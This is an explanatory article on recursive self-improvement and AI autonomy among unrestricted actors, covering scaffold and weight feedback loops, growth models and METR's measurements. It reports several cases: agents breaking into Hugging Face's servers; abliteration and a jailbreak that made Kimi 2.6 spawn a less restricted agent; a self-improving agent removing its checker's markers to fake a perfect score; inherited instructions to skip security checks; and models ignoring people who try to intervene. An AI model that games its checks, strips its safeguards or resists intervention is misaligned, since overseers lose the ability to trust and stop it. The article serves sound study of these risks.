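# Recursive self-improvement and AI autonomy in the hands of unrestricted actors, and why they are treated as threats separate from misuse

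## The two capabilities and the actors in question

Recursive self-improvement is when an AI system helps make a more capable AI system, which then does the same work better. Autonomy is how long an AI system works, and how wide a range of actions it takes, without a person directing or checking it. Public discussion of both mostly concerns a handful of large companies that train the most capable models and say they supervise those models. But people and organizations that answer to nobody can get the same capabilities, such as a hobbyist running a model on a home computer, a thief with a copied model file, a company with no safety rules, or a government. Some safety researchers treat this as a separate danger from the more familiar one of someone asking a chatbot for help with a crime.

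### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of those connections. A large model has billions of weights, which hold what it has learned and are stored in files that somebody can copy.

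Developers produce a model's weights through training, in which they run a vast number of examples through the network and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model gets something wrong. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference. "Compute" means the chips and other machinery needed for training (training compute) or inference (inference compute). Many people who could never afford the compute to train a leading system can afford some inference compute. Bengio and colleagues also report that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after the first stage of training, and from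 using more compute on each answer, rather than from making models bigger.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Users can then run and alter the model "in unrestricted ways", according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and government institutes. A closed model's weights stay on the company's servers, and users send it requests over the internet.

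A model by itself only produces output. To let it act, a programmer writes a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to run in. The scaffold might pass the model's output to a computer's command line, feed the result back in, and prompt the model for the next step. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many such steps with little or no human oversight.

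Safeguards are measures meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Developers train some of them into the model's weights, such as the tendency to refuse a request for a bomb recipe. Others, such as filters, usage logs and account bans, sit outside the weights and are controlled by the provider. Anthropic banned the accounts of customers it found using its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that it could do this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. Someone who runs a model's weights on their own hardware avoids the provider's filters, logs and bans, and can also try to train away the refusals.

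### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to seed AI

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good described how machines could improve machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", which could design better ones again, and that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the process keeps going because machines that have made themselves smarter spot further opportunities for improvement.

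Good's first step is hard to fault. If people can design such a machine, and the machine is better than people at design, then it can presumably design something at least as good as itself. But the definition doesn't justify the word "explosion", because it doesn't specify how fast the improvements come or whether each one is harder to find than the last.

Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, and the quotation often stops there, as it does in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. The full sentence, which Gizmodo reprints, adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

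Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It can start well below human level and reach or exceed that level over many rounds, whereas Good's machine must outdo every human before self-improvement begins. Yudkowsky (2002) argued in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that once an AI has any intelligence, however primitive, it can use that intelligence to build more. If he was right, self-improvement can start from a much less capable system than Good required, which matters when the actor does not own a data centre.

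Neither writer was describing today's systems. A current model's ability lies mostly in its weights, which nobody wrote line by line and which the model cannot simply rewrite like ordinary code. It can help change its scaffold, train its weights further, or build a new model, and people call all of these "recursive self-improvement". The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* found that leading companies define the term differently. Some count any feedback from AI into model improvement (weak recursion), while others count only a process that AI carries out alone (strong recursion). Weak recursion has been going on for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the newspaper that developers routinely use one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next.

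### Autonomy comes in degrees

AI systems vary in how much they need humans, and companies' descriptions of their own research fall at different points in that range. OpenAI says it has an automated "research intern" that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, which the Los Angeles Times explains as Claude completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Elon Musk, who has a commercial interest in the technology, said in March 2026 that humans at his company xAI were "gradually getting less and less in the loop", and forecast that full automation of model improvement might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027.

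How long an agent works is only one part of its autonomy. For safety purposes, an agent that works for ten hours inside one folder is less autonomous than one that works for an hour with a bank card, an email account and the ability to rent servers. An agent that can copy itself to new computers and keep the copies running is at the far end of the range.

An agent's autonomy also depends on who runs it. The model's ability determines how long it can work before it gets stuck or goes wrong, but the person running it decides whether it must ask before each command, which accounts it can reach, and whether anybody reads the log. The same model can therefore run with a person approving every step or with no supervision. Casper and colleagues report that agents' levels of autonomy rose through 2025 along with the number of releases. They also describe the agent software OpenClaw and its derivatives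 as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history, so many people outside the big companies now decide how much autonomy agents have.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Most cases of harm involving an AI system can be sorted by whether a person intended the harm and whether the system did what that person wanted.

| | The system did what the person wanted | The system did something else |
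|---|---|---|
| **The person intended harm** | Misuse | Failed misuse, or loss of control if nobody can readily stop the system |
| **The person intended no harm** | Accident: the instructions themselves led to the harm | Accident, or loss of control if nobody can readily stop the system |

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. An accident is harm that nobody intended. Loss of control means that a system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Identifying it therefore requires knowing whether anyone can step in, which the two questions don't cover. Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The broader definition is more useful for a single agent on somebody's computer, where the damage may be done long before anyone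 can tell whether control could have been regained.

Some real cases are hard to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a popular hub for sharing AI models. No one at OpenAI intended to harm Hugging Face, so this was not misuse. It was either an accident or a loss of control, depending on how readily OpenAI could have stopped the agents during the break-in.

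Recursive self-improvement and autonomy make the most difference in the bottom row of the table, because those cases contain no harmful request for a safeguard to detect. In the top right corner, a person who intends limited damage starts a system that goes further than planned, which is both misuse and loss of control.

### Who counts as unrestricted

An unrestricted actor is a person, group or state that runs a capable AI system under no effective limit from the system's developer or provider, the law, or the actor's own policy. A law against hacking, for example, applies to everybody with a computer, but it is not an effective limit on a run that no authority knows about.

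Users of open-weight models are probably the largest class. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, described such a model to CBS News as a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". A standard technique called abliteration removes a model's refusals, and a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the skill. But downloading a model does not make a user unrestricted. For example, a bank that runs one under its own compliance rules and a regulator's supervision is still highly restricted.

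Mindgard, an AI security vendor, recently demonstrated what an unrestricted user might see. Its researcher Jim Nightingale interfered with the instructions that govern Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and made it respond as if it were running in a secure test environment. The model then gave out dangerous information and set up an assistant agent with fewer restrictions than its own. Nightingale said that in theory "a jailbroken agent could spawn a swarm of self-improving jailbroken agents". That goes well beyond what he observed, because a self-improving swarm would need agents that become more capable, and the assistant only refused less. But CBS News is right that people can do this sort of thing with open-weight models without the developer ever knowing.

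Someone who steals the weights of a closed model is in much the same position as someone who downloads an open one, except that the stolen model may be the best in the world. The thief can run it without the provider's filters and logs, which stay on the provider's servers. The theft is illegal, but that doesn't limit what the model does until the thief is caught.

A developer with no safety policy trains its own models, so it doesn't need to steal or download them and has no provider overseeing it. Other developers publish what Bengio and colleagues call frontier AI safety frameworks, which commit them to specific protective measures once their systems reach set levels of ability. A developer without such a framework is restrained only by law, which varies by country. Companies that neglect safeguards are easy to find where the harm is smaller in scale. For example, Casper and colleagues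 blame part of the rise in AI-made sexual images of real people on commercial providers without effective protections.

States are an unusual case because they make the laws that would otherwise restrain them. They can also pay for their own chips. Their only remaining restraints are their own policies and their promises to other states, and outsiders have few ways to check either. Casper and colleagues' list of subjects for research still includes hardware that would let companies or even states prove they are keeping their commitments.

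The four classes overlap, as when a state steals weights or a start-up builds on an open-weight model. "Unrestricted" describes only an absence of limits, not a motive. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, the company had a good reason to want a model with fewer limits. It tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it looked like an attack, so it turned to open-weight models.

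### One night's run

Suppose a hobbyist downloads an open-weight model onto a home computer with a good graphics card, puts a scaffold around it, and tells the resulting agent to improve its own code. She gives it the scaffold's source code, a set of programming problems for measuring progress, an internet connection and permission to run commands. While she sleeps, the agent repeatedly changes something in the scaffold, tries the problems again, and keeps the change only if the score goes up.

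The hobbyist's most likely result is nothing dramatic. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and other researchers have tried for years to get models to train and improve other models. Thickstun told the Los Angeles Times that such efforts have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished AI papers and had human researchers grade the work. The agents managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. The hobbyist's task is easier for a model because a program can check the answers to coding problems automatically. Salvaggio accepts that current training makes models strong at this sort of work, so her model may well have a better score by morning.

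Suppose she does. If the new scaffold also makes the agent better at finding the next change, is that recursive self-improvement, even though the model's weights haven't changed? How much could the agent have done in eight unsupervised hours, and could it have copied itself to another machine? If it broke into a stranger's server for more computing power, "misuse" seems the wrong word because she didn't want that to happen, though she did start the agent. She doesn't work for a company with a safety policy, and it isn't obvious which law she would have broken by pressing the key. Perhaps one graphics card is too little for any of this to matter. If it isn't, who besides her could have noticed, and who could have switched the agent off?

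## What counts as recursive self-improvement, and how the feedback works

Whether the hobbyist's overnight run counts as recursive self-improvement depends on what the agent changed and whether the change made it better at finding further changes. If the agent solves more coding problems in the morning but is no better at editing scaffolds, it has improved. The improvement isn't recursive, though, because it won't make the next night's progress any faster.

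Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) define recursive self-improvement by a strict version of this test in their survey of the field, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. A system that keeps updating its inductive bias (the preferences that guide how it generalises from experience) by a fixed procedure is only "self-evolving". To count as recursive, it must also revise the procedure and use the revised version in later rounds. It can still count if people approve each change. Much of what companies call recursive self-improvement would fail this test, because their staff still design the procedure.

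The feedback loop can involve improving the scaffold, the weights or the whole research process, and these differ a lot in cost and in how much improvement they can produce.

### Changing the scaffold

Rewriting the scaffold, as the hobbyist's agent did, takes fewer resources than any other loop because it requires no training. A round can take minutes or hours.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues built an early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer, in 2023. They began with a short program, the "improver", which takes any other program, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns whichever scores best on a given measure. They then ran the improver on its own source code. With GPT-4 as the model, later improvers did better than the original, and some used search methods such as genetic algorithms, which combine the best candidates so far into new ones. With the weaker GPT-3.5,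 the improvers got worse on average, so the loop works only if the model is already good enough to make useful changes.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies the idea to a complete coding agent, one that can read files, edit them and run commands. The system keeps an archive of the working agents it has produced. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. A model reads the logs of tasks the parent failed and suggests a change, which the parent then makes to its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, the system tests it and adds it to the archive. The system keeps weaker agents too, because a change that lowers the score can lead to a better design later.

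After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. The first agent had solved 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits, so improved agents never got to improve anything, and it did worse. This comparison matters more for recursion than the headline score, because it suggests that the better agents were also better at making agents. The evidence isn't strong, though, because the experiment costs $22,000 a run and is rarely repeated.

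By round 80, the agent had better tools and better ways of checking its work, but the underlying model, which proposed each change, was the same as in round 1. A scaffold can help a model use more of its ability, but eventually there is little more to gain. A new model can easily outperform an older one with an improved scaffold. In the month the Darwin Gödel Machine paper came out, Anthropic released its Claude 4 models, which by the company's own figures solved more than 70% of a standard version of SWE-bench with a simple scaffold.

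The score may also be a poor measure of an agent's ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in one of its *Notes* that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests. An agent that edits itself to raise its score can also do so without getting better at the task. In a side experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' checking program relied on.

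Flaws can also pass from one version to the next. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on Hyperagents, a system whose agents can rewrite their own improvement procedure. Roesner and Kohno added tasks involving websites with unverified security certificates, and the system responded by writing itself a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on unrelated tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on clean data. A reviewer at a company might catch such an instruction, but the hobbyist has no reviewer.

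### Changing the weights

A model can improve by training on outputs it could already produce, if something other than the model separates the good ones from the bad. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers. They kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained on those, and repeated the cycle. On a test of common-sense questions, the resulting model did about as well as one 30 times larger trained to give answers directly.

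This loop works well for maths and code because a program can check the answers. It is poorly suited to choosing a research direction, where the answer may take months to arrive and may never be clear. Without a good filter, the loop can make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models on unfiltered text from their predecessors and found that the models first lost the rarer parts of the original data and eventually produced nonsense. Pu and colleagues cite a less obvious failure, in which the score a system uses to accept its own changes rises while its correctness, as judged from outside, falls.

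This loop improves the model itself, so it avoids the main limit of scaffold changes. But it usually runs on a training recipe that people wrote, and the network keeps its size and basic design. Anyone can run this loop on an open-weight model, though they may unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards. Pu and colleagues point to earlier work in which even harmless further training made models less safe.

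### Changing the research process

A company building a successor model can change the network design, the training data, the training method, the amount of compute and the tests all at once. AI can help with each of these by writing the code for experiments, running them, reading the results, generating training data and grading other models' answers. Each round takes months and produces a new system, which then helps build the next one.

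This is roughly the loop that Good and Yudkowsky had in mind, and the only one with no obvious fixed part. It contains the other two, since a company can use better scaffolds and self-generated training data along the way. It is also by far the most expensive. It is harder to say who is in charge of this loop, because hundreds of people and many thousands of running agents may contribute to one successor.

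The distinction between weak and strong recursion comes from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that weak recursion is normal in the history of technology. For example, smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the equipment for laying more track. Strong recursion requires a technology to plan its successor as well as build it, and Ball thinks that has never happened.

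Suppose a laboratory has five people who meet every Monday to choose goals. Agents do everything else, including designing the experiments, writing the code, training the models and reporting back. Ball would call this weak recursion, since people specify the tasks. Now suppose the agents also start drafting the goals, and the five people approve them every Monday after a quick read. If the people never reject anything and couldn't explain why one goal is better than another, the AI is doing the planning, and the laboratory has moved to strong recursion even though people still formally approve the goals. Ball sees this risk and asks that people stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact". A practical test would be how often the people change the plan, and whether the results differ when they do.

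The five people could also stop meeting. That would be a serious decision for a company with a safety policy, but an actor with no policy could move from weak to strong recursion without anyone's permission once its system was good enough to carry on alone.

Ball's distinction is about control rather than speed. The laboratory with the Monday meeting might progress extremely fast, because choosing goals takes its five people very little of the week. Ball writes that weak recursion of this kind could make AI advance faster over the next year or so than it ever has. A fully autonomous system, meanwhile, might progress slowly if good ideas run out faster than it gets better at finding them.

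### When the feedback speeds things up

A small model shows what the speed depends on. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing. Let R be the research effort going into improving it. Then the growth rate of S, meaning its percentage growth per month, is

growth rate of S = a · R · S^(−b)

The constant a measures how productive research is, and b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 0, they never get harder to find. If b is 1, every doubling of S halves the growth that the same effort produces.

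While people do the research, R grows as fast as the company can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of computers. If S doubles, the same computers do twice as much research, so R is proportional to S. Putting that into the equation gives

growth rate of S = a · S · S^(−b) = a · S^(1−b)

(with the constant of proportionality folded into a). If b is below 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as S rises. If b is exactly 1, growth is steady. If b is above 1, growth slows, even though AI does all the research and keeps getting better at it.

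Each doubling of S multiplies the next doubling time by 2^(b−1). The table below assumes the first doubling takes 6 months. The first two rows apply the formula with different values of b, and the last row adds a limit on experiments.

| Situation | b | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research | 5/6 (about 0.83) | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months |
| AI does all the research | 10/7 (about 1.43) | 6 months | 8.1 months | 10.9 months |
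| AI does all the research, compute for experiments is fixed | 5/6 (about 0.83) | 6 months | 6.6 months | 7.2 months |

In the top row, each doubling is enough shorter than the last that S becomes infinite after about 55 months. This is the mathematical version of Good's "explosion." Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then, when the system reaches some limit the equation leaves out.

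The last row accounts for one such limit, the number of chips available for experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing an AI idea usually means training a model on many chips. If the AI researchers become twice as productive but have no more chips, they will spend some of their time waiting or running smaller, less informative tests. This is commonly represented by letting R grow as S^0.7 rather than S. The growth rate then becomes a · S^(0.7−b), so growth speeds up only if b is below 0.7. With b at 0.83, a process that was accelerating now slows down, even though the AI is just as capable.

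Economists express the same condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as networks of causes and shows that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. A loop feeds itself when this product is above 1. The small model has one loop with two links. A 1% rise in S raises research effort by 1%, or by 0.7% when experimental compute is fixed. In the long run, a 1% rise in total research effort raises S by 1/b per cent, which is 1.2% when b is 5/6. The product is therefore 1.2 when nothing else is scarce and 0.84 when experimental compute is fixed.

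Cunningham and colleagues' models have more loops than the small model, including some that it rules out by holding the stock of computers fixed. They calculate, roughly by their own account, that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. A better estimate is hard to make because, as the small model shows, a modest error in b, or in how much experiments matter, moves the answer from one side of 1 to the other.

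Self-sustaining feedback is hard to detect by watching for acceleration. In the table, three doublings take about 16 months in the top row and about 20 months in the bottom one. With noisy benchmark scores, an observer would struggle over that period to tell a process that feeds itself from one that is slowing down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number" for AI, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder, and above 1 each improvement leads to larger ones. A system can pass 1 before anyone sees it speed up, or progress very fast while staying below 1. Because the crossing point doesn't correspond to any particular level of ability, a capability test alone can't show whether the feedback has taken hold.

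### What the companies measure

AI companies publish several figures on how much of their research AI does, and these are easy to misread as measures of speed. Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development describes a share of the work. If that share is measured in working time, completing it instantly would still leave 74% of the time, making the whole process about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead. OpenAI's claims about a "research intern" and the more capable automated researcher it hopes to have by March 2028 concern the length of task a system can handle.

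Lines of code are another popular measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean they did eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions the increase still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher gets done. For example, if coding counts for a third of research output and researchers can partly substitute it for other work, eight times as much code would multiply output by eight to the power of one third, which is 2. If researchers instead needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half their time, output could at most have doubled, even if code took no time to write. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and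 as concise as the old, which is doubtful for code that takes almost no effort to write. He adds that others at METR disagree with him.

Doubling what one researcher gets done also less than doubles the pace of progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up of engineering makes overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, and better algorithms require compute for experiments as well as labour. Better algorithms in turn account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes largely from bigger training runs and more data.

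Staff surveys give the highest estimates of productivity gains from AI but are the least reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the company's surveys for small samples, coarse questions and leading framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge their gains from AI.

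### METR's look inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AI companies don't pay METR for its evaluations, but they give it access and free use of their models. METR's staff worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, internal surveys and the company's spending on running agents, and interviewed about 15 employees.

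METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, the models' scores on that index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

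The figure is less certain than its interval suggests, because the interval doesn't cover the choice of method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. An estimate of 1.4 still indicates acceleration, though 1.1 indicates very little. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

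The estimated speed-up also depends on whether it counts models the public can't use. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. Feedback should make the pace keep rising, whereas a single jump could come from one good idea.

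METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably had a large role in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then on a simple reading Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

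By Ball's test, this is weak recursion. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR found no highly significant contribution that AI had made entirely on its own, but it saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with much of the assessment. He said AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much", in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

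METR's findings are consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself. AI assistance can double the pace of research once without causing further acceleration. For acceleration to sustain itself, the extra progress has to lead to enough further progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. METR did not claim to have shown that this is happening. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, and inferred a significant risk of further acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in, and it says it isn't confident in its final view.

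### The disputed evidence

The most obvious objection is that almost nobody can check the work. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Readers can see the benchmark trend and argue about it, but they can see less of the evidence for the claim that matters most for recursion, that AI is responsible for most of the current speed-up. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version, says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for this claim are among the parts removed. The 80% is therefore an expert opinion, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid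 Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed about how to read the evidence.

Anthropic's earlier publications understated how much AI was speeding up its research, so they are not a reason to dismiss the finding as hype. In August, the company told the public that the speedup was significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just under 2, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and judged that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, but agreed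 that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Ball raises a different objection, about compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but AI that writes code, designs experiments and generates data runs on inference compute, which every leading company has expanded enormously since METR's baseline period. Ball works for a competitor of Anthropic's, but the objection is a good one. In the small model, the research that AI does, R, is proportional to the quality of the software, S, multiplied by the inference compute set aside for research, K. If a company buys ten times as many machines for its agents, R goes up tenfold with no improvement in S. AI has then sped up progress, but because the company spent more, not because of the feedback. To keep speeding up this way, the company has to keep buying machines at an ever greater rate. METR's 80% doesn't separate the part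 due to better AI from the part due to more of it.

Cotra finds the same result far more alarming. She argues that because training compute kept growing at its usual pace, better algorithms must account for the whole speed-up. If algorithms normally supply 60% of progress, their contribution must rise about 2.7 times for the overall pace to double (0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 is roughly 2). Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Better algorithms depend on both research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments hasn't sped up, labour must rise by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. She therefore estimates that labour must rise about 10 times, with wide uncertainty.

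Cotra notes that this estimate of 10 fits well with the 12-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. The match is less impressive than it looks, because METR has a low opinion of those staff polls and the estimate rests on many assumptions. With a starting speed-up of 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give a 1.7-fold boost to algorithms and about a threefold boost to labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

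Cotra's equal weighting of labour and experiments also makes fast feedback less likely. If experimental compute is fixed, R grows only as S^0.5, so growth speeds up only if b is below 0.5. The more labour it takes to double progress, the less each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Experimental compute surely isn't fixed at Anthropic, as Cotra could point out, but then the acceleration again depends on how much hardware the company can buy.

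Forecasts differ widely. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and thezvi thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. METR's *Notes* include a model that Kwa published in February 2026, before most of this evidence, which predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Kwa's forecast now looks slow, since METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. But the shorter forecasts assume that the feedback loop is already above 1, which a year of benchmark scores from one company can't establish.

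How much of Anthropic's speed-up could reach people outside the big companies depends on what caused it. If it came mostly from better software, much of it could spread to anyone who gets the software. But a person with one graphics card and the same model would get very little of it if it came mostly from running enormous numbers of agents.

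## What autonomy means, from long tasks to self-copying

An agent that gets better at research overnight is still easy to stop if it runs on one computer that its owner can turn off. How hard it is to stop depends on its autonomy, which has three parts: how long it works unaided, how wide a range of actions it may take, and whether it can keep itself running. A system can have a lot of one and little of another. Computer worms have kept themselves running for years with very few kinds of actions. A coding agent might work alone on a hard problem all day but stop running when somebody closes the program.

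The simplest way to measure autonomy on long tasks is by time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI tested a version without the guardrails that OpenAI puts on the public one, so it was close to what an unrestricted actor would have if the weights leaked.

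Researchers usually measure autonomy by how hard a task an agent can finish. If they measured how long it runs, slower agents would score higher, and an agent stuck in a loop would score highest.

The second part, range of action, has no agreed scale. In practice it is the list of permissions the operator gives the agent. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, a set of safety tests covering 94 kinds of risk, argue that broader permissions make an agent's behaviour less predictable and its mistakes harder to undo. They also report that in agent tasks, models tended to fixate on the goal and ignore commands from people trying to intervene. But the list records only what the operator meant to allow, so the agent's real range is wider wherever the operator has overlooked something.

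### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, introduced the best-known measure of how hard a task an agent can finish, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

To find it, METR first pays software engineers, machine learning specialists and security experts to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

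P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1 and h is 16 hours, the model has a 50% chance on a 16-hour task, an 80% chance on a 4-hour task and a 20% chance on a 64-hour task. An actor who needs a job done reliably should therefore look at a much shorter horizon than the famous one.

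The name "time horizon" causes a lot of confusion. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The human testers start each task without any background, so they are closer to new hires than to experienced employees. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over 2 hours always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

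When METR introduced the measure in 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By 2026 the doubling time was closer to four months.

### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

METR needs both tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails to place the midpoint of the curve, and by 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed. METR (2026) counted 228 tasks in its updated set, 31 of them 8 hours or longer, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five were designed to take 16 hours or more. With so few tasks at the top of the range, a single unexpected success changes the result substantially. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval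 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

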